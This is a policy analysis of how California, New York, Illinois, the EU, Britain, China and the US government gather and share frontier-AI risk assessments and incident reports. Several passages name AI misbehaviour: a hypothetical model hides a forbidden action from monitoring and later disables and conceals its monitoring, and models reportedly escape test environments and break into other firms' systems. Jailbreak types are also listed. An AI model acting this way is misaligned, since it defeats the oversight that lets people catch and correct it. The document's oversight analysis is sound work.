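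From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The Office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report does not have to cover internal-use summaries. Because so few companies are above the threshold, even an anonymous account of one incident could identify the developer, so the Office may have to be very general.

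Starting on the same date, the Attorney General must produce a similar report on employee warnings. By then the Department of Technology must also advise the Legislature on whether to update the Act's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. That advice could change which companies have to report, but legislators would not learn from it what any company had found.

### Why internal-use assessments became confidential

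An earlier version of SB 53 required public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments. Amendments in September 2025 required confidential summaries to the Office instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this change among several meant to address opposition to the bill. Other changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

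The main argument for requiring companies to disclose internal use is that the most serious risks may appear well before release. A transparency report comes too late to address those risks, and the company never publishes one if it keeps the model internal. The committee's analysis also quotes the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which warned that capable systems may learn to deceive their overseers and that internal testing and controls therefore need oversight too. The analysis also cites their comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. That comparison supports public disclosure more than a confidential summary, because the government can keep a confidential summary from the public.

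Anthropic supported the amended bill, including the confidential summaries. It said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. It argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected. They called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from the Office. They would have preferred not to disclose trade secrets or security information at all, rather than justify each redaction. The worry about theft is reasonable, since the summaries of several leading developers would be an attractive target. It is also a reason to leave jailbreaks and monitoring details out of the summaries, which the Act allows.

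The trade groups cited Bommasani and colleagues as warning against this level of disclosure, but the passage they quoted doesn't really support them. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that developers can make general details of risks public without undermining security, but should take more care with specific vulnerabilities. On that reasoning, California could have required a public summary of each internal-use assessment, with the vulnerabilities removed, instead of a confidential one.

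### Following one internal-use assessment

In a hypothetical case, a large developer starts using a new model internally in March 2027 to write code for the model's successor. The developer reports in its assessment that the model hid a forbidden action from the monitoring software in 4 of 200 test runs. Two safety employees think this is too dangerous, but the company concludes that the residual risk is low. In its next quarterly summary, it tells the Office that the risk is low and that it is improving its monitoring.

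| Fact | The public | The Office | The Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company says it assesses internal use | Yes, in the framework | Yes, in the framework | Yes, in the framework |
| The conclusion that risk is low | Not unless the company volunteers it | Yes, in the summary | No express route |
| The 4 failures in 200 runs | Not unless the company volunteers them | Only if the summary includes them | No express route |
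| The two employees' disagreement | Not unless the company volunteers it | Only if the summary includes it | Possibly, if they report it to the Attorney General |

The employees can report to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Attorney General may then send their report to the Legislature. Legislators could therefore learn about the disagreement without receiving the summary that left it out.

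Suppose that in May the model disables part of its monitoring during ordinary work and conceals this. If the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, the company must report it within 15 days. The Office or the Attorney General may pass the report to the Legislature, and the incident should also appear, anonymised, in the annual report of January 2028. Legislators might know about the incident but not about the test results that had pointed to it two months earlier.

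If the company releases the model in September, it must publish a transparency report summarising the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework. The framework covers internal use, so on a literal reading the March assessment belongs in that report. The company could reply that the Legislature deliberately removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure, and the Act doesn't settle the point. Even if the literal reading is right, the public would learn of the assessment six months after it was made, and only in a summary that the company may redact.

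### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a tougher bill than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment that contains the final text. The amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

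Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The table compares the three laws, using the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 and the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended.

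| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law, in force | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | Law, in force from 1 January 2027; some duties from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
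| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Redaction of published documents | Allowed for trade secrets, security, safety or legal compliance, with reasons | Same | Same |
| Access to unredacted text | No specific right | No specific right | Outside auditor only, from 2028 |
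| First annual report to legislators | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that operates in those states and California will probably report to all three within 72 hours, because it would gain little by telling California later. The three states require reports on nearly the same types of incident, so the faster reports will still leave out most intrusions and near misses.

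For legislators, the New York and California laws differ most in what officials may do with an internal-use summary. New York's office may, at its discretion, send summaries as well as incident reports to "other governmental entities", and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. It may weigh trade secrets and security before doing so, whereas California's officials must. "Other governmental entities" seems broad enough to include the legislature, though the Act does not define the term. However, the drafters named particular legislators when listing who gets the annual report and did not do so here, which could suggest a narrower reading. Any report the office sends to another governmental body remains exempt from the state's public-records law.

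New York's annual report will go to the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and to the chair and senior minority member of a technology committee in each. Minority leaders will therefore receive it directly, whereas minority members of Congress often depend on a committee chair. The office may also include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, so it could describe general trends in the internal-use summaries. The Illinois report has similar scope. California's Act requires only incident information.

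New York's exemption for internal-use reports appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The legislature clearly meant to keep the reports confidential, and a court might well read the exemption that way, but someone requesting the records could use the mismatch to argue for their release. The office can make rules requiring further reporting or publication, and could use this power to ask for more detailed summaries. California's Office has no comparable power under SB 53.

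In Illinois, the Act lets officials send only incident reports, not internal-use summaries, to the state legislature. From 2028, an independent auditor will see unredacted material, while the state will receive a redacted audit report. Large developers do not have to publish frameworks in Illinois until 2028, but the duty to send internal-use summaries is not delayed. Most developers that owe Illinois a summary will probably already be writing one for California.

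The penalties are low in all three states. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum for a large developer. California's trade groups called that amount excessive for a possible paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They have a point about minor errors, although all three states base the penalty on how serious the violation is. Possible damage to its reputation probably does more than the fine to deter a large company from hiding an alarming assessment.

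### What a federal law could change

Supporters of the state laws have often presented them as a substitute for action by Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom stressed the lack of a comprehensive federal framework when he signed the bill. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, also said that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones. The Trump administration has promoted a single federal law to avoid such a patchwork.

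Proposals for national rules in 2026 included a draft called the Great American AI Act and a blueprint that OpenAI published in June. Neither can override state law, so developers must still submit the summaries and incident reports that California requires.

A federal law could displace these state reporting duties, because SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts, or overrides, it. If Congress overrode the duties without creating its own, the Office would lose the incident reports and internal-use summaries, and California's legislators would no longer learn of incidents from the annual report. If Congress instead required the same reports to a federal agency, state legislators would depend on that agency to share them.

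SB 53's requirements also do not apply to the extent that they strictly conflict with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a contract for classified testing forbade the developer to reveal the results, the developer could leave them out of its summary to the Office, but it would still have to summarise its own assessments of the same model.

Even without preemption, a state can let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following federal ones. California's Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53, so even voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable in California. But the federal standard does not have to require reports to the state, so the Office might receive no incident reports from developers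 that choose this option and would then have none from them to pass to the Legislature. These developers would still have to send the internal-use summaries, because a different section requires them.

New York requires developers that use the federal option to send its office a copy of each incident report when they send it to federal authorities, so the state doesn't lose that information. In Illinois, a federal standard qualifies only if it also requires independent audits. The Illinois option can cover the whole Act, including the internal-use summaries, to the extent that the developer meets the federal requirements.

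## What do the European Union, Britain and China ask developers to report?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the risks those models pose, report serious incidents to the European Commission and answer its questions. Developers that follow a voluntary code also send the Commission's AI Office a nearly unredacted report on each such model they release. Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models that companies agree to provide. China requires companies to file a security assessment, mostly about illegal content, with the internet regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public. None of the three gives its legislature an automatic right to read a developer's full assessment.

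### What a developer sends to Brussels

The EU AI Act, which is law, places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act has no revenue test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers' four main duties are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

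The Act leaves the form of the reporting largely open. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail in a chapter on safety and security. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta declined to sign in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it does.

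A signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of adopting it. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that the signatory must also submit a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the EU market. In this report, the EU's version of a risk assessment, the company describes the model, the risks it looked for, how it tested for them and what safeguards it added. It must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It also attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can see some of the evidence behind the scores.

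The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless a national security law that applies to the company requires them. California's officials get only summaries of internal-use assessments. The national security exception could matter to American companies, which would have to leave any classified US government test results out of their reports to the AI Office.

A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. It must update the report when the risks change materially, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

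The Code is weaker on internal use. It asks a company to describe how it has used the model, including to develop and evaluate other models, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code, like SB 53, does not specify what a developer should disclose about this. Timing is a bigger problem, because the Model Report is due when a model reaches the market, and the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page states that research and development before release falls outside the Act. If a company spent six months using an unreleased model to write its successor's code, California would normally receive two quarterly summaries, while the AI Office might receive nothing.

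The EU's Code has stricter incident reporting rules than California. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. It has ten days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the incident is enough to require a report. The report must cover, among other things, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and an analysis of the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit group. The company must then send updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Because a serious breach counts even if nobody is hurt, the Code would probably cover intrusions like those by Anthropic's models,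 most of which California's definition leaves out.

The public sees much less. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. The published summary of a Model Report must describe the results and safeguards at a high level. California requires transparency reports without the "necessary" condition, so a company that operates in both places will probably publish one system card that satisfies California.

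### What Article 78 protects

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act sets confidentiality rules for the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, public and national security, inspections and legal proceedings, and classified information. They may request only data strictly necessary for their task, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings and share confidential material with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

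Because of the duty to delete, an official can compare this year's Model Reports with those from three years ago only if someone decided that the old reports were still necessary. A parliamentary inquiry into what the AI Office was told would depend on the same decision.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published the criticism that Article 78 creates a structural imbalance between secrecy and regulators' access. That seems overstated for the largest general-purpose models, because the article mainly limits what officials may do with information they already have, and other provisions let the Commission demand a great deal. The stronger objection concerns everyone outside the regulator. For example, Article 78 gives the European Parliament no protection comparable to what Congress has under FOIA.

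Once the European Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, a company cannot keep a passage secret merely by marking it confidential. Under the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, the Commission may ask the company to justify each confidentiality claim, supply a readable version with the secrets removed, and briefly describe each removal. If the company does not comply, the Commission may presume that the material contains no secrets. It may also decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. The company then has a week to object, and if it does, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision before disclosing anything. These rules do not apply to Model Reports submitted in the ordinary way, so nobody routinely tests the confidentiality claims in those.

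### The Commission's powers and its first requests

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

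The Commission normally begins with a request for information, a binding demand that states its legal basis, what the company must supply and by when. If the answer is insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself. The implementing act lets it demand access to the source code, the model's weights and the systems that run the model, at least equal to the access the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also tell the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing. It may appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with the developer or another provider within at least the previous 12 months. In an emergency, it can impose interim measures on preliminary evidence of a breach, such as keeping a model off the market.

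The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, sending two sets of requests described in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked leading developers about security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. Some news reports, including Arab 48's, gave 30 as the number of companies in the safety inquiry, which probably overstates its breadth. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

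On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. Officials confirmed in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them. But Virkkunen said the Commission, though it was receiving incident reports, had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as wanting to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to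 monitor.

This early test of the EU's system had mixed results. The reports arrived, but each described one event, and nobody had to combine them. Virkkunen said the gaps also arose because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A five-day deadline helps little if a company takes three months to notice a breach, as Anthropic did with its earliest incident.

The Commission also has limited means of checking what developers tell it. By May 2026, before its powers took effect, it had met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. It can now order access and is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, argued in November that the Act's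 most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

### What the European Parliament can see

The Act gives the European Parliament no right to see a Model Report or an incident report. Parliament receives the Commission's periodic reviews of how the Act is working, which need not describe any particular model. Members can ask the Commission written questions, but the answers are public, so they are unlikely to contain much that a company considers secret. Committees can question Virkkunen and her officials, and can invite a developer's executives, who are free to decline.

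The European Parliament gets access to confidential documents through the Commission. Under an agreement between the two institutions, senior members such as committee chairs can request documents, which a limited group may then read under security rules. The Commission can attach conditions or refuse. If a committee asked for a complete Model Report, the Commission would presumably cite Article 78 and might offer a summary or a closed briefing instead.

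An individual member of the Parliament can also use the EU's public access law, like any citizen. That law lets the Commission withhold documents if releasing them would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Two members joined the November open letter. Such a letter may be as effective as any other option for a member who does not chair a committee.

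### A commercial model in a defence ministry

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act to the extent that they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified, and to private contractors as well as ministries, according to the text reproduced in *Article 2* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The same paragraph preserves member states' powers over national security.

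Suppose a European defence ministry licenses a commercial model in 2027, and a contractor retrains it on classified material to help plan air operations. The developer has already sent the AI Office a Model Report on the commercial version, and its duties for that version continue because it still sells the model to hospitals and banks. The ministry's system falls outside the Act, so the AI Office has no right to the contractor's test results. Those results go to the ministry, and national law determines whether the defence committee of the national parliament may read them.

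Suppose the contractor finds a prompt that makes the system ignore its safeguards, and the flaw comes from the commercial version. If the developer knew, it would have to consider whether the flaw changed its risk assessment enough to require an updated Model Report. But the ministry might classify the finding and not tell the developer. Even if the ministry told the developer's cleared staff, secrecy law could force the company to redact the flaw from the report. Brussels would then have a report that, without breaking any rules, omitted a weakness in a model on sale across Europe.

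The exclusion ends if someone later uses a military system for civilian purposes or law enforcement, according to the EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, which explains the provision. The Act would therefore apply if the ministry lent its system to the police to monitor demonstrations. The boundary is less clear for counter-terrorism, which a ministry might call national security and a court might call public security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that this distinction is hard to draw and creates legal uncertainty.

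Article 2(3) excludes AI *systems*, while the duty to report applies to general-purpose *models*. The text does not directly exempt a company that builds a large model solely for defence ministries, but such a company would probably argue that it had no duty to report to the AI Office, relying on the member states' power over national security.

### Britain: access by agreement

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator and cannot require a company to hand over a model, a risk assessment or anything else. Companies cooperate voluntarily and have given AISI access that others did not get. In May 2026 it was the only European authority that had tested Mythos Preview directly, according to The Decoder. The Commission did not have access to the model, although it had statutory powers that AISI lacked.

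AISI said in 2024 that it would publish a selection of its results, leave out proprietary and security-sensitive information, and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. In April 2026, for example, it published its finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not prove that the model could break into a well-protected company. A legislator could learn from this that the danger had grown and how far to trust the finding, without AISI publishing a working attack that a reader could copy.

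Other findings go only to the developer. When AISI and its US counterpart tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's non-public classifiers, they found universal jailbreaks as well as ways to insert hidden instructions into a model and disguise requests in cipher. Charnock and colleagues report that the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. The public learned what kinds of attack had worked, but only the companies learned how to reproduce them. Results that bear on national security can also stay within government.

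The arrangement lets AISI see sensitive material early, because a company risks little by showing it. It also gives AISI a reason to be tactful, since a developer that disliked a published finding could decline the next test. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has affected what AISI publishes, because they have no list of the evaluations it left unpublished.

### Who in Parliament can question AISI

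The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examines the department that runs AISI, so it is the obvious body to ask. It can call the minister and AISI's officials, request documents and take evidence in private, but civil servants give evidence on behalf of their minister, who largely decides what they may disclose. The committee can also summon company executives who are in Britain, although the Commons has few practical ways to punish anyone who refuses. Committees of the House of Lords and the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy can also take up the subject, but none of these committees normally sees classified information.

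Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ under the Justice and Security Act 2013. Its members come from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them, and each House then votes on the nominees from that House. The committee sends its reports to the prime minister, who can remove material that would harm the agencies' work before Parliament receives them. The published version must indicate that material has been removed. Ministers can also withhold certain sensitive information from the committee.

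AISI is not one of the three agencies that the Act names. The Intelligence and Security Committee could most easily examine AISI's work through GCHQ, if GCHQ had helped with a test or used the results. This could leave a gap in oversight. If AISI and GCHQ together found that a commercial model could disable a power grid, the science committee could question AISI but not read the classified result. The Intelligence and Security Committee could ask GCHQ for the result, but it is not generally responsible for overseeing whether the government regulates the model's developer.

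### China: filing before launch

China's binding *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, including general chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator.

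The provider first applies to the Cyberspace Administration's provincial office. It submits its own security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and accounts that officials can use to try the service. The standard for these assessments lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Most of the risks concern content, such as challenges to state power, discrimination and breaches of personal rights. A long filing can therefore contain little about whether the model could help someone build a weapon or could evade its developer's control. Companies do not need to make this filing for models they use only internally.

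The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of the services that have completed the process and their providers. A separate register of algorithms briefly describes how each one works and what it is for. The assessments and test results stay with officials, who must keep trade secrets confidential. The measures do not provide for sending filings to the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

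### What happens if the report is thin

Suppose a developer tells each recipient only that its new model's cyber risk is "acceptable", and gives no test results.

| | EU AI Office | Britain's AISI | China's Cyberspace Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it demand more? | Yes, by binding request | No, it can only ask | Yes, before accepting the filing |
| Can it test the model? | Yes, including the weights and source code | Only with the access the company allows | Yes, through the service, before launch |
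| Can it stop the release? | Yes, in serious cases | No | Yes, by not accepting the filing |
| Can it impose a penalty? | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | No | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension, plus penalties under other laws |
| What can the public see? | A summary, where the Code requires one | Whatever AISI decides to publish | The service's name and basic details |

The Cyberspace Administration has the simplest remedy, because the company cannot lawfully launch until officials accept its filing. But those officials might not notice a thin cyber section, since the assessment is mainly about content. The AI Office would notice, because the Code specifically calls for test results and samples. However, its remedies take longer, and the model may be on the market while the Office waits for an answer.

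AISI would have to rely on its relationship with the company. If the company let AISI test the model, AISI could replace the missing evidence with its own, which may be more useful than a longer report from the developer. If the company refused, AISI could tell ministers, but they would have no statutory power to order the test.

Incident reporting is weak well beyond the European Union, Britain and China. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries for the China-based World Internet Conference, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so regulators in the rest may receive no incident reports.

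## What happens when the US government tests commercial models in secret?

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, but developers' voluntary agreements with a small testing centre in the Commerce Department remained in place. The centre was founded under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results, though CAISI did publish some, including security weaknesses it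 found in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate, classified process. The government now offers to measure commercial models' hacking ability before release, using a secret benchmark and threshold. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order does not provide for any report to Congress. The rules for taking part are not classified, but the White House has declined to publish them. Legislators therefore have no routine way to find out which models the government tested, what it found or what it asked companies to change.

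### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the White House's 2 June order required the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, to build the scheme within 60 days. They had to consult several other offices, including the National Cyber Director in the White House and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The order does not mention CAISI by name.

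The scheme starts with a classified benchmark that tests a model's cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The agencies also had to set a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director, in consultation with other officials. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director also makes the final decision on each model. Her reading makes practical sense, because developers can ask for a ruling and the order names nobody else to give it.

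A developer can ask for that ruling while the model is still under development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The government helps choose these partners, who can use the model before everyone else, so the public launch could come well over a month after the government first gets access. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

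Access comes with terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Companies have good reason to want these terms, since an unreleased model is valuable and the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract attackers. The order leaves open whether the terms allow an agency to pass its findings to Congress. A promise to a company probably would not entitle an agency to refuse a committee's request, but a cautious official might cite the promise to delay an answer.

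The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Agencies therefore can't use the order itself to make the scheme compulsory, but the government keeps its other powers, including export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

The scheme is voluntary, so it could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join. The Congressional Research Service adds that it could fail if the criteria are too narrow or the review too short. Even a perfect cyber benchmark would not detect a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon.

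### Who learns the results

The order does not specify who decides when it is "appropriate" to share an assessment with developers and researchers, though Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, assumed it was the NSA Director. Hickok points out that many people who defend American power grids and hospitals against hackers would not learn the results.

She also notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. She claims that FOIA requests can't reach the benchmark or its results, which is probably right because both are classified. The framework, which sets the rules for taking part, is unclassified, so an agency would need some other exemption to withhold it.

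Congress can still ask for the results. The intelligence committees have the best claim because they oversee the NSA, though the agency decides what is significant enough to report. The committees that oversee the Commerce Department could question NIST, which may know less because the order gives it only a consulting role.

CAISI's public reports used to give legislators another source. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause those reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo, relaying that article, added that CAISI would probably keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

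Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He supported the NSA's part in testing but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He cited CAISI's work on DeepSeek, which had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

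CAISI had not resumed publishing by 8 November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent leader. Its $10 million budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two anonymous former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it did, because they have no reports to compare with later government statements.

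### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restrictions

The government used export controls, not the new scheme, for its first major intervention against a released model. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and was available to far fewer customers. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

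The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country, but they can also treat giving a foreign national access to technology inside the United States as an export, which is why the directive applied inside Anthropic's own offices.

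The government did not publicly explain its concern. Its letter to Anthropic gave no specific details, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, and it had received only verbal evidence of one. It described the technique as asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and Anthropic said rival models could find them without a jailbreak.

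Anthropic had an interest in making the finding sound trivial, and officials may have known something they did not tell the company. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS News that officials feared users could get around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons. That sounds more serious than Anthropic's account, but the reporter had few specifics. Without the evidence, neither the public nor most legislators could judge who was right.

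Early government access did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic said it had tested Fable's safeguards before launch with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It had also warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would exist. The disagreement was over how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government should withdraw a product, and no public rule set that threshold.

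The Commerce Department partly relented on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that an annex to the letter listed the approved organisations, and that their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. Lutnick also wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating.

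On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls on both models. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). That could mean a stronger classifier, closer monitoring of customers, a promise about future launches or something else. An overseer would need to know which it was to judge whether the restrictions had made anyone safer.

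On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. No rule required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It released the model more widely on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given its approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic cases together amount to licensing.

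The argument is persuasive about those weeks, because one company lost access to its market until officials were satisfied and another waited for approval. It is weaker as a description of the law, since the government could not have fined OpenAI merely for refusing to limit its launch. The Center for American Progress also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But an informal licence is harder for Congress to oversee than a formal one, because officials need not issue a written decision and a committee may therefore have little to request.

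### The senators' letter

On 3 August, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, to ask for an explanation. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers but objected to the process. They argued that because Congress had delegated the power to control exports, the executive branch had to keep Congress fully informed of how it used that power.

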